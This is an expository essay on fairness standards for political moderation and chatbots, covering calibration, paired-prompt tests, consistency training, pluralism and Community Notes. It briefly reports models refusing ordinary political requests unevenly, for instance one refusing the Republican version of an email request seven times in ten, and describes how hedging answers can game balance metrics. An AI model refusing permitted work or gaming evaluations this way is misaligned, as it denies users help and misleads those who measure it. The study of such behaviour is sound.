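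Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, accept that equal error rates are not necessary in every conceivable case. They reply that such cases don't generalise, and neither do the examples in favour of calibration. They count a practice as unfair if it is wrongful discrimination, which usually means that it leaves members of a socially significant group worse off than others. Which standard matters depends on how the scores affect people. In one of their examples, a recommendation system's uncalibrated scores mislead one group of users and so harm it. In another, a decision-maker's scores are just as uncalibrated, but the error rates are equal and neither group loses anything.

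This reply seems right for moderation, where a flag can lead to a warning label or to removal. A warning label is information for readers, and if labels on one party's posts are less reliable, readers will learn to distrust them or will believe too many, so precision and calibration matter most for labels. Removal affects the author. Unlike the sunny days in the forecast example, an innocent author can be wronged by a false flag, and gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally reliable on both sides. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, recommend that developers keep measuring conflicting standards, since each represents a view of fairness that some people hold. For a platform, this would mean publishing both precision and false positive rates for each side.

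### What calibration misses

A calibrated classifier can still be grossly unfair. If it ignored content and scored every post by A's supporters at 40% and every post by B's at 20%, it would be perfectly calibrated. With a threshold of 30%, it would remove every post by A's supporters and none by B's. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, the illegal American practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A bank could reject creditworthy black applicants by scoring everyone on their postcode alone, and its scores could still be calibrated by race.

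Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose multicalibration as a remedy. It requires scores to be calibrated in many overlapping groups at once. The developer chooses a tolerance, α, and a collection of groups, 𝒞, whose members a simple program could identify from the data. For every group in 𝒞 and every score *v*, the average true probability among members who received that score must be within α of *v*.

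Suppose a classifier gives a score of 60% to 800 posts by A's supporters that contain a slur. In 500 of them the author uses it as an insult, and 90% of these break the rule. In the other 300 the author quotes it to condemn it, and 10% break the rule. That makes 450 + 30 = 480 violations, or 60% of the 800, so the classifier passes an ordinary calibration check. It would fail a multicalibration check if 𝒞 included people who quote slurs, and the developer would have to separate the two kinds of post.

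The training method searches for a group and a score where the predictions are off by more than the tolerance, corrects them, and repeats until it finds no more such errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the method can start from any existing predictor without reducing its overall accuracy. This is an advantage over equalising error rates, which usually reduces accuracy. But the method needs enough labelled examples from each group, so it gives very small groups little protection.

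Pursuing accuracy can also mean treating groups differently, which many people who want politically neutral moderation would dislike. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that a fair tool should take sex into account, because ignoring it overstates women's risk. The same reasoning could apply to party. If a slogan is usually a threat when party A's supporters write it and usually a joke when party B's do, the most accurate classifier will score the same words differently depending on the writer's party.

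"One rule for all" can mean applying one threshold to the best available estimate, or making the same decision about the same words. A platform has to choose between them whenever an author's politics help predict violations. There is a good case for the first meaning in bail decisions, because the court is trying to predict what a person will do. A moderator is judging something already written, so the case for considering the author's party is much weaker.

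### Suspensions and Community Notes

Much of the political argument about moderation starts from a gap in sanctions between conservatives and liberals. JD Vance and other Republicans have attributed it to political bias, according to Reason. In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) confirmed that Twitter had suspended conservatives more often, but argued that an unbiased policy could have had the same result.

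In a study described in MIT Sloan's *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024), researchers identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and randomly sampled 9,000 of them. Half had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half one supporting Joe Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, a ratio of 4.4.

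Mosleh and colleagues then compared the news the two groups had shared before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites. Because conservatives often distrust fact-checkers, politically balanced groups of ordinary people also rated the sites. By either set of ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that the difference remained when only Republicans rated the sites. Seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023, showed a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news.

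This is good evidence that the two groups behaved differently and that equal suspension rates are therefore the wrong test. It is weaker evidence that Twitter applied one rule to everyone, because the ratio of 4.4 compares suspended accounts, while the similar ratio of four compares links. Sharing a link to an unreliable site also doesn't necessarily break a rule, and platforms suspend accounts for spam and threats as well as falsehoods. The researchers say they have not ruled out bias and that the gap in suspensions is not evidence for or against it.

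Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, avoided two of these weaknesses by studying individual posts on X and using judgements from users instead of fact-checkers. Under X's Community Notes program, users propose corrections, called notes, to posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. The researchers collected 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. They inferred the party of each post's author mainly from the accounts the author followed, and used a language model to settle unclear cases.

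Republicans wrote 60% of the posts that attracted a proposed note. Of the 19,569 notes that raters found helpful, 70% were on Republican posts, or 2.3 for every one on a Democratic post. That share was highest for health, at 82%, and lowest for the economy, at 64%. Democrats wrote more of the posts in a random sample of 474,394, so the imbalance was not simply due to Republicans posting more.

If a proposed note counts as a flag and a helpful rating confirms it, precision was 10.4% for Republicans' posts and 6.8% for Democrats'. After the researchers controlled for topic, follower count and similar factors, the odds that a note would be rated helpful were still 63% higher on Republicans' posts. One explanation is that people challenge Democrats' posts on weaker grounds, which would be the opposite of the bias usually alleged. But Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a lower base rate can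 also reduce precision, so this gap cannot establish a double standard against Democrats, just as unequal suspensions cannot establish one against Republicans.

Renault and colleagues conclude that the people who write notes cannot have caused the imbalance. If Democrats were just writing more notes, the requirement for agreement across the political divide should have shrunk the gap, but the gap grew. This argument is persuasive against one-sided flagging, but it doesn't cover posts for which nobody proposed a note, and a note's failure to win agreement doesn't prove that the post was accurate. The process has also changed since then. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of notes between September 2025 and March 2026, and that their notes were rated helpful more than twice as often as notes by people.

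### When the parties dispute the labels

The impossibility theorems take the labels as given, so they can't help people who disagree about which posts break the rule.

In the first version of the invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of innocent posts on each side. Suppose A's supporters object that half of A's 400 supposed violations are ordinary political opinion, and suppose the classifier flagged 80% of these, as it did the rest. By the supporters' count, A wrote 200 violations and 800 innocent posts, and the classifier flagged 220 of the innocent ones. The classifier and its flags haven't changed, but the false positive rate is now 27.5% for A and still 10% for B. The two parties also now have the same base rate, so the theorem no longer explains the gap.

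Neither calibration nor multicalibration would expose this problem, which Corbett-Davies and Goel call label bias, because both rely on the disputed labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues expressly leave bias in the data aside. In criminal justice, police may arrest black people more often than white people for the same minor drug offence, so a tool trained on arrests will exaggerate the risk that black defendants pose. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that researchers often use violent offences instead, because arrests for those are thought to be more reliable. A platform could similarly look at rules that leave little room for interpretation, such as a ban on false polling dates. If the gap between the parties is large for "misleading" claims about immigration but disappears for polling dates, there is reason to suspect the immigration labels.

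Fresh labels would be more direct evidence. An auditor could draw a random sample of posts, including ones the classifier never flagged, remove the authors' names, and have supporters of both parties judge each post against the written rule. When both sides agree about a post, neither can easily blame the label on the other's bias. The auditor can calculate error rates for these posts and report the disputed ones separately. The auditor could also sample extra posts from just above and just below the classifier's threshold. If borderline posts from one party break the rule less often than those from the other, that is a sign of a double standard, which average error rates can hide.

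The balanced panels in Mosleh and colleagues' study are a step in this direction, but they rated whole news sites, and people may distrust a site partly because they have never heard of it. Ratings of individual claims would be more convincing. Even then, agreement about which posts break a rule would not settle whether the rule is good. Supporters of both parties might agree that a post violates a ban on questioning election results, even if one side thinks no platform should have such a ban.

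## The case for treating mirror-image requests alike

The third view of fairness compares cases in pairs, which avoids disputed counts of rule-breaking posts. Its proponents want AI systems to treat two requests the same way if they differ only in their political side. Someone still has to decide whether two cases are alike, and most objections to the view start with that decision.

### Similar cases, similar outcomes

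*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links the idea to Aristotle's conception of justice as consistency. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into an inequality, now usually called individual fairness:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *K* × *d*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* and *y* are two cases, and *d* measures how different they are for the task at hand. *M*(*x*) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for *x*, and *D* measures how far apart two such sets are. The constant *K* limits how quickly these probabilities may change as the cases change. Dwork and colleagues scale *d* so that *K* is 1. Then if two posts are 0.05 apart and the platform removes the first with a probability of 90%, it must remove the second with a probability between 85% and 95%.

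A single removal threshold violates this condition. If the threshold is 75%, a post with a 76% chance of breaking the rule is always removed and one with a 74% chance always stays up, so nearly identical posts get opposite outcomes. To meet the condition, a platform would have to raise the probability of removal gradually as the chance of a violation rises, which means deciding borderline cases partly at random.

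The condition doesn't generally produce equal rates either. Dwork and colleagues prove that it guarantees similar rates for two groups only when the groups' members are similar overall, and the supporters of Party A and Party B in the invented example aren't.

A system can meet the requirement to treat similar people alike simply by treating everyone the same. A moderator who deletes every post, for example, is consistent. Dwork and colleagues therefore have the developer choose the system that does its job best among those that meet the requirement. Developers who apply the idea to chatbots face the same problem, because a chatbot that refuses every political question is also consistent.

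Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying *d*, the measure of similarity, is among the most challenging aspects of their framework. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, so that the company making the decisions doesn't also define similarity. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another option, bringing in a human arbiter.

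### The same person on the other side

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare each person with the same person in a different group. With *G* for the party and *X* for everything else the system observes, their condition for a supporter of Party A is

Pr(*Ŷ*(*G* ← A) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A) = Pr(*Ŷ*(*G* ← B) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = A)

The arrow means "had the party been". Given the system's data on this supporter of party A, each possible prediction must be as likely as it would have been if the same person had supported party B.

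Working out what would have been different requires a causal diagram. Kusner and colleagues give a car insurance example whose diagram has four boxes: race, aggressive driving, owning a red car, and having accidents. An arrow runs from race to red cars because members of one race like them more. Arrows also run from aggressive driving to red cars and to accidents, but none runs from race to accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars is trying to identify aggressive drivers, but it also overcharges careful drivers of that race.

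The same diagram applies to moderation, with party in place of race, a slogan in place of the red car, hostility in place of aggressive driving, and breaking a rule in place of accidents. Suppose people use one slogan for each point of hostility, and A's supporters add two more out of habit. An A supporter who uses three slogans has a hostility of 1, and would have used one slogan as a supporter of B. A classifier that counts slogans would therefore score this person 3 as a supporter of A and 1 as a supporter of B. Subtracting two from the count for A's supporters would make both scores 1, but the classifier would have to know the person's party. Kusner and colleagues make the same point about the insurer, which can introduce unfairness by leaving race out of its calculation and remove some by including it.

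However, counterfactual fairness is too strict for most political moderation. It generally allows a system to use only facts that group membership doesn't influence, unless the influence cancels out, as in the slogan example. What people write about politics depends heavily on their party. If joining a movement led someone to start posting threats, the strict definition would forbid the platform from treating that person differently because of the threats. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some of these influences, but somebody has to choose which ones.

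Testing a chatbot is easier in one respect, because the tester can write and send the other side's request instead of having to imagine it.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

AI companies took up the idea under political pressure. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes President Trump's executive order demanding that chatbots from companies doing business with the government be free of political bias. Axios adds that companies had already begun adjusting their policies in response to Republican complaints. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compares answers in pairs, while OpenAI's evaluation scores them one at a time.

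The method in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) starts with two requests on one contested topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The company wrote 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Some requests ask for a persuasive essay, a story or a joke. Others ask what research supports a position, or whether the chatbot would support it. The model answers each request in a separate conversation of a single turn, and another model grades the answers in three ways:

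- Even-handedness is the main grade. It asks whether both answers help the user with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives records whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example through caveats or counterarguments.
- Refusals records whether the model declined to help.

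In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, and refused 5% of requests, while Llama 4 refused 9%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any, and Anthropic had found that system prompts can change the scores appreciably.

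Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic repeated parts of the test with other graders. Sonnet agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on whether a pair was even-handed 94% of the time, and with OpenAI's GPT-5 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Sonnet and GPT-5 differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains in an appendix that this was because GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer was polite but vague, or in which both were helpful but one was clearly more persuasive, while Sonnet failed them. The two graders applied different standards of equal treatment, and their high rate of agreement doesn't show which standard is right.

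Anthropic's later models have scored higher on even-handedness. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gave 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6 in April, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described it in September as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) put Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 at 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a website run by AI systems, found no information on the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error for the October score. In its own test of 36 pairs, judges from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them, which is consistent with a true rate from 82% to 100%. In a repeated trial of one email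 request, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once.

A score of 99% leaves little room to tell good models apart, and the test's requests may not resemble ordinary use. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 5.75% of those in the United States touched on politics, policy or social issues. Users were following the news, researching policy, learning about candidates and dealing with government services. Many of the test's tasks are requests for one-sided writing, and a model could pass them all while giving lopsided answers to a neutral question about where two candidates stand.

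### Two scores and two ways to cheat

The same models look much less consistent when the test is harder. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call covert political bias, meaning differences in emphasis, tone or scepticism that a reader would have trouble spotting in a single answer. They don't count a strong opinion as bias in itself. They give the example of someone who hates cats but isn't biased against them, because they dislike all animals equally.

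They drew up 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each pair they asked how good, bad, right or wrong the subject is, in five different wordings, which makes 1,000 paired questions. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers on two scales:

- For Sentiment Consistency, the judge reads both answers together and decides whether they show no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. A list of 38 techniques guides the judgement, including loaded words, selective caveats and blaming individuals on one side but circumstances on the other.
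- For Helpfulness Consistency, the judge reads each answer separately and decides whether it is unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

One pair of requests asked GPT-5.5 to criticise Islam and Christianity. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion, then listed five problems, which it attributed to laws in some countries, extremist movements and patriarchal interpretations. It ended by distinguishing criticism of ideas from condemnation of Muslims. For Christianity, it gave ten criticisms, from institutional abuse and colonialism to political authoritarianism, and attributed most of them to Christianity, its teachings or its institutions. It also included caveats, noting that many Christians are compassionate. Each answer is defensible on its own, but together they show a double standard, because the model separated Islam from the harms done in its name and didn't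 do the same for Christianity.

Phan and colleagues use two scores because a model can game either one alone. A model that hedges every answer will look balanced but be unhelpful. Claude 3 Opus, an old model, came close to this. It scored 48.6% for Sentiment Consistency, higher than any frontier model in the main comparison, but only 24.4% for Helpfulness Consistency. Phan and colleagues expect a model that agrees enthusiastically with whatever the question implies to score higher on helpfulness and lower on Sentiment Consistency, since each answer manipulates the reader toward the view implied by the question.

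That second prediction is less certain, because a model can also treat both sides alike by arguing for each with equal enthusiasm, at least when the user openly asks for advocacy. With prompts worded "Argue that", Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment, its best result on both. Its sentiment score fell to 18.0% when the wording was "Tell me how good" or "how bad".

The name Helpfulness Consistency is also misleading, because the metric averages over all answers and doesn't compare the two sides. A model that fully helped the left and half-helped the right would score 75%, and so would one that scored 75% on each side. A score close to 100% does rule out a large gap, since at 95% the two sides can differ by at most 10 points. At 76%, GPT-5.5's score, they could differ by as much as 48.

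### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, to do better. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two sets of 500 prompts. The first set contains questions about how good or bad a particular left-wing or right-wing position is. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers to these for helpfulness from 0 to 5, and the model received a reward that rose from −4 for gibberish to 2 for a well-supported answer that also showed awareness of strong objections.

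The second set simply asks the model to tell the user about a topic. For each topic, Gemini had already written two "anchor" answers, one with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin, under instructions to avoid false claims. It placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 (as left-wing as the left anchor) to 5 (as right-wing as the right anchor), and also graded its substance from 0 to 2. The reward is the product of two numbers:

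reward = *r*(slant) × *r*(substance)

Each answer's score is its slant term multiplied by its substance term. The slant term is 4 for a balanced answer, 2 for a moderate slant and 1 for a strong one. The substance term is 0 for an empty answer, 1 for fence-sitting and 3 for a real conclusion. A balanced answer that reaches a real conclusion scores 12. With a moderate slant it scores 6, which is still more than the 4 for balanced fence-sitting. An empty answer scores 0, however neutral it sounds. Rewarding balance alone would create an incentive to hedge, and multiplying the terms removes it.

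The training moved Qwen3-14B from well below the frontier models to above them on both scores.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
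| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

The gains carried over to tests the model hadn't trained for. On Anthropic's paired prompts, Qwen's score rose from 82% to 98%. Another test used the model's choices between outcomes for different groups of people to estimate how many lives from one group it treated as equal to a given number from another. Before training, its valuations of people with various political orientations differed from its valuation of moderates by a factor of about 28 on average. After training, the factor was about 5, a big improvement but still far from equal.

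Qwen's own policy preferences changed less, moving from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden sits at −9.4 and Donald Trump at 9.7. The most consistent model in the study therefore still leaned clearly to the left, which supports the claim that consistency and lean are separate properties.

Claude Opus 4.7's score depends heavily on the test. It scored 95% in Anthropic's own evaluation, 90% when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's prompts, and 39.3% for Sentiment Consistency. Adding Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness raised the last figure to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness from 64.3% to 52.4%. Those instructions tell Claude to end a persuasive piece by presenting opposing views, and Phan and colleagues' judge marks an answer down if it discusses such views at length. Anthropic wants readers to hear both sides, whereas Phan and colleagues want users who ask for one side to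 get it. A chatbot could apply either policy equally to left and right, so requiring consistency doesn't settle which policy is better.

### Who decides what mirrors what

The results of a paired test depend on how the pairs are chosen. Phan and colleagues chose theirs by hand to be recognisable counterparts in American and Western politics. Some are close matches, such as Planned Parenthood and the NRA, which are both large advocacy groups, but others are doubtful. Affirmative action is a policy, while meritocracy is an ideal that many supporters of affirmative action also claim to hold. The list also pairs the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes, empathy with logic, and femininity with masculinity. If a model is harsher about Fuentes than about Piker, the judge may record a left-wing bias, though many conservatives would also be harsher about Fuentes.

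Dwork and colleagues' inequality lets outcomes differ by as much as the cases do. Paired tests are stricter because they in effect set *d*, the distance between cases, to zero for every pair, so any difference in treatment counts against the model. A better test would estimate the distance first. Supporters of both parties could say how closely each pair matches, and the tester could drop the poor matches or expect less symmetry from them. The tester could also report results pair by pair, so that critics could see whether a model's score depends on the disputed pairs.

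Some complaints have no mirror image, so a two-sided test can't address them. One example is a Green's or a libertarian's complaint that chatbots ignore third parties. Phan and colleagues say the method would work in multi-party systems if the topics were changed, but with five parties there are ten possible pairs for each question, and many policies have no obvious opposite.

### When one side has better evidence

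Suppose ten sound studies examine a policy, and eight find that it works. An honest chatbot can cite eight studies when asked for evidence in favour, but only two when asked for evidence against. A judge looking for equal strength of evidence would find the two answers unequal. Axios notes that several researchers have found in practice that a model that focuses on accuracy can look biased when the facts favour one side of a contested issue.

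Phan and colleagues reply that their training affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone. Their list of manipulation techniques includes false balance, which means presenting a fringe view as equal to a consensus. But the list also includes applying more scepticism to one side's claims. The judge has to decide which of the two a response shows, and that depends on what the evidence supports, which is often the point in dispute. Their evaluations measure framing, helpfulness and preferences, so they can't show whether the trained model stayed accurate.

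A tester could hold the evidence constant by giving a chatbot an invented study that finds a tax cut raised employment and, in a separate conversation, the same study with the result reversed. The sample size, method and size of the effect would be identical. If the chatbot called one study convincing and the other preliminary, stronger evidence couldn't explain the difference, although a result that contradicts earlier research does deserve more doubt. Treating mirror-image requests alike is much easier to defend as a standard for how a model weighs evidence than as a demand for equally strong answers.

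### Models judging models

Language models used as judges can grade thousands of answers, but they may share the biases they are supposed to find. Phan and colleagues used different models for training and for the main evaluation, and repeated the evaluation with three more judges.

| Judge | Sentiment Consistency, before → after | Helpfulness Consistency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.9% → 61.5% | 51.6% → 95.1% |
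| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.4% → 56.6% | 45.5% → 95.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1% → 59.8% | 53.8% → 96.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20.6% → 45.2% | 32.2% → 87.1% |

The improvement is large under all four judges, and the trained model came first every time. This is good evidence that it didn't just learn to score well with Gemini, which graded it in training. The ranking of the frontier models does change with the judge, although Phan and colleagues say that the ranking of the models stays the same. On the average of the two scores, GPT-5.5 ranked first of the six they re-scored when it was its own judge, and fourth under each of the other three. The gaps are small, so its first place may be luck, but either way the order of the models in the middle of the table isn't very reliable.

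All four judges are language models trained on similar text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who vote differently. A blind reading by supporters of both parties, as suggested earlier for moderation labels, would be a stronger check.

### The midpoint between two spins

The training has a weakness that changing the judge can't fix. It rewards Qwen for landing each answer halfway between a left-wing and a right-wing version, not for treating two mirrored subjects alike, so the result depends on how far from the centre Gemini placed each version. If the right-wing version is mild and the left-wing version is extreme, the halfway point is left of centre, and the training rewards left-leaning answers as balanced.

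Phan and colleagues acknowledge this and tested four models as possible writers of anchors. GPT-5.5 did badly. In 55% of its pairs, the left and right versions showed little or no visible difference, and in 1.9% of cases it refused to write the right-wing version or slanted it to the left. Gemini produced usable pairs 97.6% of the time. But Phan and colleagues checked whether the two anchors differed and leaned in the intended directions, which doesn't establish that they were equally far from the centre. They suggest human-written anchors as a possible improvement.

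Even perfectly matched anchors wouldn't make the midpoint correct. If one side says a programme costs $10 billion and the other says $50 billion, the true figure may be $12 billion. Questions of value may have no correct answer, and the midpoint shifts whenever one party becomes more extreme. Phan and colleagues concede that the midpoint on an issue is "not necessarily the consensus position". They suggest developers might instead aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate before recommending a policy.

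## The case for reflecting the range of public opinion

The midpoint between two parties may be a position that hardly anyone holds, so people who take the fourth view of fairness use the opinions of the whole public, including its disagreements, as the standard.

The case begins with an argument from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, that any reply to a contested question conveys an opinion, even a refusal. If so, the public's views seem a more legitimate guide than those of a company's staff or the people it pays to compare answers. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, add that post-training usually fits a model to the average preference, and so treats disagreement between people as noise.

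### Comparing a model with a survey

Santurkar and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of American adults to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They recorded the probability each model gave to each answer, rather than a single reply. After excluding refusals, they compared these probabilities with the shares of Americans who had chosen each answer, overall and in 60 demographic groups.

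Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, *W*, which is the least work needed to turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step, such as from "a great deal" to "a fair amount", costs 0.1, and moving them two steps costs 0.2. For a question with *N* answers,

alignment = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

and a model's score is the average over all questions. Suppose the public splits 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer has a distance of 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1, so it scores 0.67. A model that chooses at random scores 0.83. A fairly high score can therefore come from indifference.

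None of the nine models matched the public well. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All of them matched people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly.

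OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to liberal, educated and well-off Americans, though on religion some of them were closer to conservatives. The most recent, text-davinci-003, scored 0.721 for closeness to liberals and 0.683 for closeness to conservatives. But ada, an OpenAI model that had only been pretrained, scored 0.798 for liberals. Post-training seems to have moved the later model away from everyone, though least from liberals. Few groups of people are as unanimous as text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer and whose approval of Joe Biden was above 99%.

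### Knowing opinions and voicing them

Newer models have the same problem when they speak as members of the public, but they are better at describing what the public thinks. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested both abilities on 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew survey. In one test, models answered interview questions as if they were respondents, and the researchers added up their answers. In the other, models predicted the survey's percentages. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the real results, where lower is better.

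| Model | Speaking as respondents, base → post-trained | Predicting the percentages, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.457 → 0.703 | 0.492 → 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 → 0.573 | 0.605 → 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 → 0.643 | 0.460 → 0.347 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.267 (post-trained only) |

Assigning equal percentages to every answer would give a distance of 0.582. Post-training made all three models worse at answering as the public, but made two of them clearly better at predicting the public's answers. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about twice their true size, while the base models shrank them to about 70%.

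*Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports a similar gap in GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on 84 policy questions. The model's direct predictions were closer to the real distribution of opinion than its simulated respondents' answers were in 77% of 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated respondents agreed with one another far too much. A chatbot's narrow range of answers is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know what the public thinks. A developer who wanted users to see the range of public opinion could have the chatbot report it.

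### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a system can represent divided opinion. Suppose that 50% of the public wants a large rise in the minimum wage, 30% wants a small one and 20% wants none, and that users ask a chatbot what the government should do.

- An Overton-pluralistic chatbot gives every user all the reasonable answers. It would set out the case for a large rise, a small rise and no rise. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable.
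- A steerable chatbot faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A user who asked for a trade unionist's view might get the case for a large rise, and one who asked for a free-market economist's view might get the case against any.
- A distributionally pluralistic chatbot gives each answer as often as the population does. Of 100 users, about 50 would hear that it favours a large rise, 30 a small one and 20 none.

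Santurkar and colleagues' score measures distributional pluralism, which suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. It is a strange way to advise voters, since each user would get one opinion at random and never learn about the others. Overton pluralism is a better fit for most political questions, though a model that achieved it could still do badly on a multiple-choice test that allows only one answer. Sorensen and colleagues accept that the kinds of pluralism can conflict and that each suits different uses.

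Researchers have begun to train models directly for Overton pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to teach one small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

X's Community Notes program represents a divided public differently, by looking for corrections that both sides find helpful. This approach is called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain the algorithm, which they developed at Twitter when the program still had that name. Users rate a proposed note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The algorithm predicts the rating *r* that user *u* gives note *n* as

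*r* = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and the user intercept, *i*ᵤ, is how generously this user rates. The user factor, *f*ᵤ, and the note factor, *f*ₙ, represent viewpoints. The predicted rating goes up if they have the same sign and down if they have opposite signs. The note intercept, *i*ₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for the other terms, and it must reach 0.40 for the note to appear.

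The algorithm learns the factors from past ratings by finding the values that best predict them, without labels for which users are on the left or right. It also penalises large values, five times as heavily for intercepts as for factors, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint wherever it can. According to *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024), a note that splits raters by viewpoint therefore gets a large factor and a small intercept, and one that both sides like gets the reverse.

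In an invented example, 100 people rate each of two notes. Eighty belong to a camp with a factor of +1 and 20 to a camp with a factor of −1. For every rater, μ and the user intercept add up to 0.2.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings, larger camp | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Helpful ratings, smaller camp | 2 of 20 (10%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| All helpful ratings | 74 | 71 |
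| Note factor | 0.40 | −0.025 |
| Note intercept | 0.30 | 0.525 |

Without the penalties, the predicted rating is 0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ in the larger camp and 0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ in the smaller one. For Note 1 these must equal 0.9 and 0.1, so its intercept is 0.30 and its factor is 0.40. Note 1 would win a simple vote, but only Note 2 reaches the threshold. The intercept depends on the average of the two camps' approval rates, so the larger camp gains nothing from its size. Even if all 80 of its members approved of a note, at least 20% of the smaller camp would also have to approve for the note to reach the threshold.

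Twitter's own tests were encouraging. In a survey, people who saw a misleading post with a note that the algorithm had scored highly were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than people who saw it alone. In an experiment on the site, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the posts. As bridging should, the algorithm chose notes that both parties rated more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and about three among Democrats.

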